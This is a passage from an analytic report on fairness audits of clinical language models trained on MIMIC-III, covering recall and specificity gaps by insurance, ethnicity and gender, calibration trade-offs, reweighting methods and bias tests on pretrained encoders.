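In their small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. Without the second figure, the first could easily be misread as a demographic effect. The comparison is imperfect because the team had reworded one of the prompts in the original condition, and they claim no demographic effect from it.

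Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that a model always chooses the most likely next word, removed the disagreement in three of the four models run locally. A model on an outside company's servers still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers lowered the main model's floor by 39%. Both changes alter the system being tested, so the results may not apply to a hospital that uses single answers at the default temperature.

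### Which gaps remain?

The insurance gaps are the hardest to attribute to chance. Medicare patients had 33 recall gaps, where we would expect about three by chance. Correction removed almost none of the insurance results, and the direction of the gaps held across 100 seeds. More than half of the patients are on Medicare, so a few cases also have less effect on these results.

The evidence for Hispanic patients is good but narrower. All seven recall gaps remain significant after correction, as do 15 parity gaps and 16 specificity gaps. In these parity gaps the heads flagged Hispanic patients less often, and in the specificity gaps they raised fewer false alarms among them. Specificity depends on patients without the condition, who make up most of the 159 Hispanic test patients for nearly every diagnosis, so the specificity gaps don't come from a handful of cases. We would also expect lower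 recall if the heads gave Hispanic patients lower scores in general. But the same 159 people, or most of them, appear throughout, so a new sample could give different results.

All ten recall gaps remain for patients of "other" ethnicity, and the rerun also averaged ten. But only two parity gaps and five specificity gaps remain, so this result depends more on small numbers of true cases. I would therefore trust it less than the Hispanic result.

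The remaining recall results are weak. Six gender gaps survive correction, but the rerun found only about three in half the tasks, and roughly half of those gaps could be false alarms. Asian patients have several gaps, but with no consistent direction. Black patients have two gaps left after correction, and white patients have none.

Recall may still differ between those groups. *KAISEN* warns against treating an estimate from too few patients as evidence that no disparity exists. If true recall on the shock task were 70% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, for example, a test set of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five.

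## Can an accurate, calibrated model still show gaps?

A model can predict every patient's risk correctly and still have lower recall in one group, because recall and specificity depend on how many of the group's patients are at high risk as well as on how accurate the predictions are. The audit's insurance gaps are hard to explain by chance, but they could arise this way, since Medicare patients are mostly old and their risks may differ from those of other patients.

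### Correct risks, unequal recall

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B. A model gives each patient a risk of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and these risks are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Group A has more patients at high risk than group B.

| Predicted risk | Patients in A | Cases in A | Patients in B | Cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 700 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 200 | 80 |
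| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 220 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only the patients with a risk of 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 210/400 = 52.5% | 70/220 = 31.8% |
| Specificity | 510/600 = 85.0% | 750/780 = 96.2% |
| Flag rate | 300/1,000 = 30% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Precision | 210/300 = 70% | 70/100 = 70% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

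All three of the audit's gaps are large, although the model predicts every patient's risk correctly and ranks patients equally well within each group. Recall is lower in B because most of its patients are at low risk, and there are enough of them to produce many cases even though few of them have the condition. Of B's 220 cases, 150 are in patients with a risk of 0.1 or 0.4, whom the model doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 92.5% in A and 68.2% in B, but widens the gap from 21 to 24 points.

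Most groups in the audit had either higher recall and lower specificity or lower recall and higher specificity, and groups with higher recall generally had higher flag rates. Differences in risk would produce this pattern. Medicare patients resemble group A, while Hispanic and privately insured patients resemble group B.

The pattern doesn't prove that risk is the cause, though. Scores that are too low for Hispanic patients would produce the same pattern. Checking calibration in each group would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report calibration by group, and they gave base rates only by gender.

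*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) gives some base rates from a re-examination of the death model of Harutyunyan and colleagues. That model reads physiological measurements instead of notes, but its patients come from the same benchmark as the audit's. Death followed 8.1% of Hispanic patients' intensive care stays and 12.9% of White patients' stays, which fits the lower recall and higher specificity the audit found for Hispanic patients. The pattern doesn't hold for patients of "other" ethnicity, who had the highest death rate, 18.7%, but also low recall and high specificity in the audit. The comparison is loose, because death is only one of the audit's 57 tasks and this "other" group probably includes patients with no recorded ethnicity, whom the audit dropped.

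Differences in risk also don't explain the audit's results for Black patients well. A difference in base rate normally pushes recall and specificity in opposite directions, but both were mostly lower for Black patients. If these gaps occurred on the same tasks, they would suggest that the scores are worse at separating cases from non-cases among Black patients. Röösli and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that used no notes, with a lower AUROC for Black patients than for White patients, even though fewer of the Black patients died.

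### Why the criteria conflict

The false-positive rate, or FPR, is 1 minus specificity. For a group with base rate p, it follows from the other measures:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot \text{recall}$$

In group A this gives 0.667 × 0.429 × 0.525 = 0.15, and in group B 0.282 × 0.429 × 0.318 = 0.04. If a better model raised recall in B to A's 52.5% and kept precision at 70%, the FPR in B would be 0.06, still less than half of A's. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, two groups can match on precision, recall and FPR together only if their base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. In its simulation of 20,000 people, with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, the gap in error rates did not close at any threshold.

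A parallel result applies to the scores before anyone chooses a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-cases. In our example, only the first condition holds, since cases average 0.54 in A and 0.40 in B, while non-cases average 0.31 in A and 0.17 in B.

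The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If cases average x and non-cases average y, then

$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

If x and y are the same in both groups, so is the right-hand side, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect predictor, with x = 1 and y = 0. Calibration also rules out equal average scores across all patients, a version of demographic parity, because each group's average must equal its own base rate.

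Neither result prevents a calibrated score from having equal recall and specificity across groups at one particular threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) formulates the problem of finding the most accurate score of this kind. But by the first equation, if recall and FPR are equal and base rates differ, precision must also differ, so flagged patients in different groups have different chances of disease.

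Choosing which criterion to give up is a moral question. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) examines the competing criterion, calibration, and defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrongful on the face of it. Under that definition, a failed statistical test is evidence of unfairness only if a further argument shows why the difference wrongs someone.

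### How much of the insurance gap is age?

Some Medicare patients are under 65. *A Data Book* (2026), from MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, puts their share of beneficiaries at 11.1% in 2023. USAFacts' *How many people are on Medicare?* gives a higher share, 16%, for 2015, which is closer to the years MIMIC-III covers. They tend to be seriously ill, and in 2023 Medicare spent twice as much per person on them as on beneficiaries aged 65 to 74 ($26,781 against $13,334). Medicare patients therefore differ from others in illness as well as age.

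The risk of death in MIMIC-III rises steeply with age. Röösli and colleagues report a death rate of 5.6% for stays of patients aged 18 to 29, 11.1% at ages 50 to 69, 16.5% at 70 to 89 and 21.8% at 90 and over. The rate was 15.3% for patients with Medicare, 10.3% for those with Medicaid and 10.2% for those with private insurance. A model that estimated these risks perfectly would tend to flag a larger share of Medicare patients than of other patients, correctly predict a larger share of their deaths and raise more false alarms among them.

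Zhang and colleagues gave the heads each patient's age, but this doesn't remove the gap. Age helps a head estimate risk, and if risk rises with age, better estimates make old and young patients' scores differ more.

Performance also differs by age in other medical models. Jones and colleagues found higher recall for Medicare patients in MIMIC-IV and link this to their models' better scores for older patients. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes decision trees that find the patient characteristics that best separate good from poor performance. Across several clinical risk models, the trees repeatedly selected age, female sex, blood pressure and Killip class, a grading of heart failure after a heart attack. The subgroups they found depended on the performance measure.

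Researchers have debated this question for chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues that shares three authors with the 2020 audit, found that image models wrongly labeled patients healthy more often in historically underserved groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that a single threshold should be expected to produce such differences when groups differ in age and disease rates. In one of the datasets, 7% of White women over 40 had an X-ray with no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. A model that reflects these rates will label younger women's X-rays clear more often, and some of those labels will be wrong.

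*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that, in newer X-ray models, groups more often misclassified as healthy were less often misclassified as ill. The gaps were especially large between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40.

Comparing patients of the same age would show how much of the audit's insurance gap remains. Suppose recall is 70% for older patients and 40% for younger ones, whatever their insurance. If 90% of Medicare cases and 20% of privately insured cases are in older patients, overall recall is 67% for Medicare and 46% for private insurance. This 21-point gap disappears within each age group. If a gap remained within age groups, the cause would have to be something else that differs with insurance, such as other illnesses, poverty or the way staff write notes.

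Zhang and colleagues don't report an age-matched comparison. Age was already among their inputs, so they could have made one as a first step toward separating true medical differences from unwanted bias, which they describe as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

Matching patients by age would be hardest when comparing Medicare with private insurance. A 50-year-old on Medicare usually has a disability or kidney failure, and a 75-year-old whose main insurance is private is unusual in other ways. The comparison would therefore include only a small number of atypical patients, and a gap between the two groups could reflect differences in illness even at equal ages. Also matching on severity scores and existing diagnoses would help, but it would leave even fewer patients.

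Medicaid and private insurance are easier to compare, because both mainly cover people under 65. The audit's largest-difference rule hides this comparison whenever Medicare is the furthest group from both. Röösli and colleagues compared the two groups for the death model. Death rates in the test set were nearly equal, at 8.5% for Medicaid and 8.3% for private insurance, so the base rate can't explain why AUROC and AUPRC were distinctly worse for Medicaid. The result is fragile because the test set probably contained only about two dozen deaths among Medicaid patients, but it reappeared when the team retrained the model on another hospital system's patients.

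The same model significantly underestimated the risk of Medicare patients, possibly because age is not among the 17 measurements it uses. At least part of any Medicare gap therefore comes from errors in its risk estimates rather than from correct predictions.

Age could contribute to ethnic gaps too. In the MIMIC-IV data that Jones and colleagues used, the median age was 63 for White patients and 51 to 52 for Hispanic patients. If the difference is similar in MIMIC-III, an age-matched comparison might shrink the audit's gaps for Hispanic patients, which are the most convincing of its ethnic results.

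AUROC can show gaps too. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict death from 43,005 intensive care stays and found that AUROC tended to be lower in groups with higher death rates. One likely reason is that age helps separate high-risk from low-risk patients when their ages vary, but much less when nearly all of them are old. A Medicare group can therefore have both the highest recall at a shared threshold and the lowest AUROC, as it did for GatorTron.

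### What the best possible model would do

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked when equal performance across groups should be expected at all. They started from the optimal predictor, which gives each patient the true share of cases among all patients with the same inputs:

$$f^*(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$$

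The optimal predictor is P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y given inputs X, such as the notes. No model with the same inputs can estimate risk better. If the inputs also include the patient's group, A, the optimal predictor is P(Y = 1 | X, A). An optimal predictor is always calibrated for the population as a whole, but a model can be calibrated without being optimal.

Whether such a predictor performs equally well for two groups depends on how the groups differ. The table lists the simplest cases and what optimal prediction guarantees in each when the model has no access to group membership.

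| What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example | Calibrated in each group? | Equal recall and specificity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Risk for patients with the same inputs | One group is older | Yes | No |
| How inputs relate to the outcome (outcome shift) | The mix of inputs | Equally ill patients die more often in one group | No | No |
| How many are ill (label shift) | How the illness looks in the data | Pneumonia is more common in one group, but the notes on it are alike | No | Yes |
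| How illness shows in the data (presentation shift) | How many are ill | Nurses record symptoms in less detail for one group | No | No |

Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once, and the guarantees then no longer hold. If the model does have access to group membership, optimal prediction guarantees calibration in every row but does not guarantee equal recall and specificity in any of them. It does not guarantee equal performance on every measure in any setting. More data or a better model would not change this, because the result already assumes the best possible model.

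Our example with groups A and B is a covariate shift, since patients with the same inputs have the same risk. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower recall for women to more complex combinations of illnesses, which make any one illness harder to detect. That would be a presentation shift.

Label shift is the special case that matters most for a recall audit. Under label shift, pneumonia may be more common in one group, but the notes on patients who have it look alike in both. A model that uses only the notes will then have equal recall in both groups, however accurate the model is. A recall gap in such a model would therefore mean that the disease presents differently in the two groups or that staff record it differently.

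Pfohl and colleagues simulated this with one input, which we can think of as a laboratory value. It averages 1 in cases and −1 in non-cases, with a standard deviation of 1, in two equally large groups where 50% and 10% are ill. With a threshold of 0.5, their settings imply these results for an optimal predictor:

| Group | Blind to group: recall | Blind to group: specificity | Told the group: recall | Told the group: specificity |
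|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ill | 72% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% ill | 72% | 92% | 46% | 98% |

Adding patients' group as an input improves the model's risk estimates but creates a recall gap of 38 points between the two groups. Without that input, the model has no recall gap, but its risk estimates are wrong for both groups. Patients it scores at 0.5 have a true risk of 70% in the first group and 21% in the second.

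This special case applies only loosely to the audit. The heads did not receive gender, language, ethnicity or insurance as separate inputs, but notes contain words such as "he" and "she", and a neural network could predict gender from the audit's representations with an AUROC of 0.92. Notes on men and women with pneumonia therefore differ slightly even when the disease and its description are the same. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs nearly reveal the group, an optimal model behaves as if the group were an input. A gender gap in recall could then come from different base rates alone. That is plausible for coronary atherosclerosis, which is much more common in men, but less so for the many diagnoses with similar rates in both genders.

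### Weighting patients to match a group

To find out whether a particular difference explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison. One chooses a variable V, such as age, and gives every patient in the whole population a weight equal to the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. The weighted population then has the same mix of V as the group. Its performance is

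$$M_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = P(A = a \mid V = v_i)$$

where m is the measure for one patient. For recall, the sums include only cases, and m is 1 for a flagged case and 0 for a missed one. The test statistic is the group's actual performance minus that of the weighted population:

$$T_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a} m_i - M_a$$

Here n is the number of patients in the group, or the number of cases in the group when the measure is recall. If T is zero, the difference in V accounts for the gap between the group and the population.

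Let V be the risk score in our first example. Of the 1,000 patients with a score of 0.1, 700 are in group B, so all 1,000 get a weight of 0.7. The weights are 200/600 at a score of 0.4 and 100/400 at 0.7. After weighting, the 2,000 patients count as 700, 200 and 100 patients at the three scores, the same numbers as in group B. Recall in the weighted population is 31.8%, the same as in B, so T is zero and the difference in risk explains the whole gap.

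Now suppose that the model underestimates some risks in B, and 60% of B's patients with a score of 0.4 are ill. Recall in B falls to 70/260 = 26.9%. In the weighted population it is 30.0%, so T is −3.1 points. Most, but not all, of the 26-point gap between A and B still comes from the mix of scores. T understates the rest because the comparison population includes B's own patients. Weighting only group A to match B would give a difference of −4.9 points. The understatement would be considerable for Medicare, which covers more than half of the audit's patients.

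The meaning of the comparison depends on V:

- If V is the inputs, a T of zero means that the model performs equally well on similar patients from the group and the population.
- If V is the outcome, the weights equalize base rates. This can explain gaps in overall accuracy, precision or flag rate, but it leaves recall unchanged because recall already compares only cases.
- If V is the score, the comparison tests whether the same score means the same risk in each group.

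An age-matched comparison is the same method with age as V. It would be far easier to run on the audit than matching on the notes, because age is one number per patient, while each piece of text is represented by 3,072. Pfohl and colleagues estimate the weights by training a second model to predict the group from V, and their simulations had 20,000 test patients. The audit has 159 Hispanic test patients, so weights estimated from the notes would be very unreliable.

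The team also tried the method on Californian census data. Differences in inputs explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. Input differences generally did not explain much of the gap when predicting public health insurance, and knowing a person's group improved those predictions for nearly all groups. The comparison thus helped distinguish the two situations even without knowing how the variables caused one another.

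The comparison's main weakness is that it can make a bad model look acceptable. If a head misses most diseases when a note is short, a group with shorter notes will have lower recall, and weighting by note length will make T zero. Yet a better head might have found the diseases in those short notes. The comparison shows that the model fails equally on similar patients, but it doesn't show that the failures are unavoidable. This matters for the audit because its heads were weak on some tasks, such as uncomplicated diabetes. Testing a stronger model on the same patients would show whether a gap shrinks with better prediction.

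The method also takes the recorded outcomes as correct and the patients as representative, which hospital data may not be.

### When an explained gap still matters

A sick patient in group B has a 68% chance of being missed, compared with 48% in group A, even though the predicted risks are correct. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that a patient wrongly declared healthy gets no treatment when they need it most, and that this harm is the same whether the cause is a biased model or a difference in base rates. Bernhardt and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the cause still determines the remedy, because better thresholds or reweighted training can address differences in age and disease rates but cannot repair wrong labels.

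The hospital also chooses the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces missed cases across both groups from 340 of 620 to 100, but raises false alarms from 120 to 480. Even though the recall gap remains, this may be a good trade for both groups if the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but probably not if it is surgery.

A calibrated model can also be clearly unfair. Suppose the model uses no information about individual patients in B and gives each of them a risk of 0.22, the group's base rate. Its predictions for B are perfectly calibrated, but it now flags nobody in B and misses all 220 cases, while still catching 210 in A. Weighting by score would not reveal the problem either, because the same score still means the same risk in both groups. The AUROC within group B would reveal it, because it falls from 0.76 to 0.5.

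Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness is not a property of a model alone, but depends on how the decisions based on it affect patients. The right comparison therefore depends on the decision:

| Clinical decision | Main comparison between groups | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Give flagged patients a second look or a harmless test | Recall at the threshold in use | Base rates, calibration and false alarms |
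| Give flagged patients an invasive test or risky treatment | Specificity and precision | Recall, since avoiding false alarms can mean missing more cases |
| Tell a patient or family the risk | Calibration | Whether the scores distinguish patients within each group |
| Give scarce beds to those at highest risk | Calibration and ranking across groups | Flag rates, to see who gets the beds |
| Choose between two models for a treatment with known benefits and harms | Net benefit of each model within each group | The number of missed cases |

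Net benefit combines correct flags and false alarms in one number:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

N is the number of patients, and t is the threshold, which sets how many false alarms are worth one detected case. At t = 0.5, a false alarm counts as much as a detected case, so net benefit is 0.12 in group A and 0.04 in group B. Group B's is lower because it has fewer cases to find, which again doesn't mean its predictions are worse. Net benefit is more useful for comparing two models on the same patients. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, giving the model each patient's group often raised recall and lowered specificity, or the reverse, so those two measures alone couldn't show which model was better. Net benefit improved along with the accuracy of the risk estimates.

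## Do the gaps come from the pretrained model, the notes or the labels?

The 57-task audit can't separate these three possible sources, because all of its heads used versions of one pretrained model, along with notes and billing codes from one hospital. Other studies show that gaps can arise without any pretraining, that hospital staff write differently about different groups of patients, and that errors in the recorded diagnoses can create or hide a gap. How much each contributed to the audit's results is still unknown.

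### Filling in the blank

Besides training heads, Zhang and colleagues tested their language model directly for associations between gender and illness. They wrote template sentences in the style of clinical notes, such as "this is a 50 yo ___ with a hx of heroin addiction", where "yo" means "year-old" and "hx" means "history". BERT learned by guessing hidden words, so it can give a probability for any word in the blank. For words that refer to men and words that refer to women, they computed

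$$\text{score}(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{sentence})}{P_{\text{baseline}}(w)}$$

The baseline corrects for words that are likely whether or not the sentence mentions the disease. Suppose the model gives "man" a probability of 0.30 when the sentence mentions diabetes and 0.20 when it doesn't. The score for "man" is then log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the probabilities for "woman" are 0.10 and 0.20, its score is about −0.69. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used a version of this test for occupations and calculated the baseline by hiding the occupation as well as the pronoun.

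Zhang and colleagues ran the test on eight topics, using SciBERT before and after further training on MIMIC-III notes. The differences below are the average score for male words minus the average for female words, calculated from their results.

| Topic | Men among patients with the topic in their notes | Difference before clinical training | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | +0.54 |
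| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13 | +0.62 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | +1.07 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | +0.04 | +0.72 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | +1.86 |
| High blood pressure | 55.8% | −0.02 | +0.84 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25 | +0.35 |

Before clinical training, the difference was significant for two topics, heart disease and mental illness. Afterward, it was significant for seven topics, all except painkillers, and leaned male in each.

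The male majority in the notes can't fully explain the shift, though Zhang and colleagues attribute it to that majority. About 56% of the patients are men, and so are 56.3% of those with diabetes in their notes, so at this hospital a mention of diabetes barely changes the odds that a patient is male. Yet a difference of 1.07 means that mentioning diabetes multiplies the model's odds of a male word by about e^1.07, or 2.9, compared with the baseline. For mental illness, the model favors male words even though most of those patients are women. The model seems to have learned more than how often each disease occurs in men and women, and Zhang and colleagues themselves suspect that its associations exceed the biological ones.

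The number of topics with significant differences deserves less weight than the size of the differences. Topics had between 256 and 18,000 templates, and many templates differ only in a synonym or an abbreviation, so the test counts near copies as separate evidence. This is probably why SciBERT's difference of −0.13 for heart disease, with 18,000 templates, was significant while its much larger difference for painkillers, with 480, was not. But the templates were the same before and after clinical training, so their number doesn't explain the rise from two significant topics to seven.

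Zhang and colleagues also give an example about race. They had SciBERT complete a sentence about where a patient who "became belligerent and violent" was sent. SciBERT's completion was "hospital" for a "white" or "caucasian" patient and "prison" for an "african", "african american" or "black" patient. This is a single sentence, and SciBERT had not yet been trained on MIMIC notes. The researchers didn't run the scored test for race, language or insurance, so that test has no bearing on the insurance gaps.

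### Do such associations predict errors?

The fill-in-the-blank test is what researchers call an intrinsic measure, because it tests which words a model predicts. A recall gap depends on which patients a classifier misses, so it is an extrinsic measure. Many papers have assumed that the two kinds of measure are correlated.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked this assumption with a design that partly resembles the audit's. They froze an older type of word embedding, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and trained systems on it to detect hate speech and to resolve coreference (work out whom a pronoun refers to). They deliberately varied how stereotyped the embeddings were and, for each version, compared the strength of the stereotypes with the gaps in recall and precision.

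They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and embedding methods. The clearest relationship was in coreference, where the stereotypes and the test both concern gender and occupations, but it appeared only with word2vec, one of the two embedding methods.

Another of their results shows that the choice of representation can still matter. With unaltered fastText embeddings, precision in English hate speech detection was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but with unaltered word2vec embeddings it was 4 points lower. The measure of stereotypes did not predict such changes in the gap. The recall gap was 6 points with both embeddings.

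Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he" rather than "she". When they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones before training, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gender gaps across the 28 occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions. In a regression, the share of women in an occupation's training examples explained far more of the gap than the pretrained model's pronoun scores did, which suggests that the gaps came mainly from the biographies.

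Even so, the training data isn't easy to fix. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pretrained model's gaps barely changed. Their results apply only loosely to the audit, because fine-tuning can overwrite the associations a model starts with, while a head on a frozen model can't change the vectors it receives.

Some evidence does point to the pretrained model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning can reduce it in later tasks. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave large language models written instructions without changing their weights. The models' gender bias for 40 occupations correlated at 0.94 or more with the bias in their next-word probabilities, though the researchers make no causal claim. They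 measured both biases with the same metric on the same sentences, so a high correlation is not very surprising. The correlation is also a poor guide to the size of the bias. One model, Llama 3 8B, was 28 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on counter-stereotypical ones when judged by its word probabilities, but only 5 points more accurate after seeing a few worked examples.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how closely the words and data behind the two measurements match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' comparison with word lists taken from the applications. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) started from a published case in which an intrinsic measure strongly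 predicted gaps in use. The relationship almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure came from a different dataset.

By this standard, the fill-in-the-blank test and the audit's recall gaps are a poor match. The test uses the model's guess for one word in a short invented sentence, while the heads use the start marker's vector from real notes. The shift from two topics to seven shows that clinical training changed the model's associations with gender, but it is weak evidence that those associations caused the gender gaps.

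### Comparisons the audit did not make

The most direct way to test whether the pretrained model contributes to the gaps is to replace it while keeping the patients, labels and training procedure the same. Zhang and colleagues made only one such comparison, between their model and versions of it trained to carry less information about a patient's group. They did not compare it with another text representation, an untrained encoder or the structured inputs alone.

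| Input to the heads | What similar gaps would suggest |
|---|---|
| SciBERT's vectors, before training on MIMIC notes | The hospital's notes did not add the gaps during pretraining |
| Vectors from the same network with random weights (an untrained encoder) | Gaps arise without any pretraining |
| Word counts from the same notes | Gaps arise without a neural language model |
| Only age and the three severity scores | Gaps arise without the text |

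The comparison with SciBERT would have complemented the fill-in-the-blank test. If associations learned from the notes cause gender gaps, the gaps should be smaller with SciBERT's vectors.

In these comparisons, a change in the gap could reflect lower accuracy rather than the loss of something learned in pretraining, because a weaker representation misses more cases in every group and also changes how many patients the threshold rule flags. Comparing the heads at the same overall flag rate would help. So would checking whether they miss the same patients, since two heads can have equal recall gaps for different reasons.

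The word-count model that Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi trained in 2019 already shows that a gap can arise without pretraining.

### Notes that differ by group

If nurses and doctors write differently about different groups, any model that reads their notes could perform better for some groups than for others. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured such differences in nursing notes on 28,032 patients from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III dataset) and 29,807 from a New York hospital. They removed words that state a patient's race, such as "Black" and "Caucasian", and trained models to tell Black patients from White patients. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

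The best model for predicting race from these notes combined two methods based on word counts, so recovering race doesn't require a pretrained model. A fine-tuned SciBERT did worse, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it processed each note separately, and a single note classified as Black was enough to classify the patient as Black.

Some of the words that predict race reflect differences in illness, such as the higher rates of sickle cell disease and asthma in Black patients. Others are harder to justify. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. The phrase "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race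 lowered the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.73.

Differences like these could lead to missed cases. Pallor, for example, is a sign of heavy bleeding. If a head relied on the word "pale" to detect gastrointestinal bleeding, and nurses seldom noted pallor in Black patients, the head would miss more of their bleeds. Nobody has shown that this happened in the audit. To find out, clinicians could read the notes of missed cases in each group and check whether they contained evidence that the model failed to use. If the notes contained no such evidence, no model could have identified those cases from the text.

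Human readers would struggle to notice that a model had inferred race. Adam and colleagues showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses.

Notes also differ in how often they contain stigmatizing language. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, labelled 754 notes from MIMIC-IV, about half of them on patients who are transgender, nonbinary or otherwise outside the usual two categories. They found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of these patients' notes and in 25.5% of notes on a comparison group with a roughly similar mix of age, race and language. Without counting misgendering, the first figure was still 41.8%. They found the patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the sample over-represents notes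 that discuss gender. The audit could not have examined this group, because MIMIC-III's gender column has only two values. Xue and colleagues did not study whether such language makes a diagnosis harder to predict.

Information can also be missing altogether. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) describe three ways this affects some groups more than others. Patients with poor access to care have fewer tests and a less complete medical history. Guidelines based on one population may not prompt doctors to order the right tests for another. And doctors who don't expect a disease in a certain group may not look for it.

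They study missing measurements, such as laboratory values, which analysts often replace with an average or another estimate. They show that two ways of filling in missing values can produce equally accurate models with opposite gaps, one favouring a marginalised group and the other harming it. The audit's heads used severity scores that depend on such measurements. If a missing value counts as normal, a patient who had fewer tests will look less ill than she is.

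### Does a classifier use what it could know?

A neural network could predict gender from the audit's vectors, but this doesn't show that a pneumonia prediction head uses this information, or that using it causes a performance gap.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (August 2026) also trained small classifiers on a frozen model, which makes their chest X-ray study, *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, a useful parallel. They used Rad-DINO, a pretrained image model with 12 layers, and trained classifiers for eight findings, such as pneumonia, on different sets of four layers. Then they measured how well the patient's race could be predicted from each version.

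| Layers used | AUROC for predicting race | Gaps in detecting disease |
|---|---|---|
| Early (2, 3, 4, 5) | 0.86 to 0.88 | Among the largest |
| Late (9, 10, 11, 12) | 0.95 | Smaller |
| Evenly spaced (3, 6, 9, 12) | 0.94 to 0.95 | Among the largest |

The early layers had some of the largest gaps, but they should have had the smallest if encoded race were the main cause. The late and evenly spaced layers encoded race about equally strongly but differed in their gaps. Gupta and colleagues conclude that one has to measure subgroup performance directly for each task, and can't infer it from how much a representation reveals about patients. They used a single dataset and compared groups only by AUROC, so they could have missed gaps in recall at a fixed threshold.

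Preston, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Toward structuring real-world data*, took another approach and checked whether the words their model relied on revealed patients' ethnicity. The model used pathology reports, radiology reports and operative notes to identify where in the body a cancer had started. It was right for 69.6% of White patients but only 48.3% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The researchers examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the final vector. Fewer than 2% of the tokens with the highest weights revealed ethnicity, for example through a surname or a place name.

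This check is limited because attention weights don't necessarily explain a prediction, as Preston and colleagues acknowledge. A filter for surnames and places would also miss words like "husband" and "pale", which helped reveal race in the study by Adam and colleagues.

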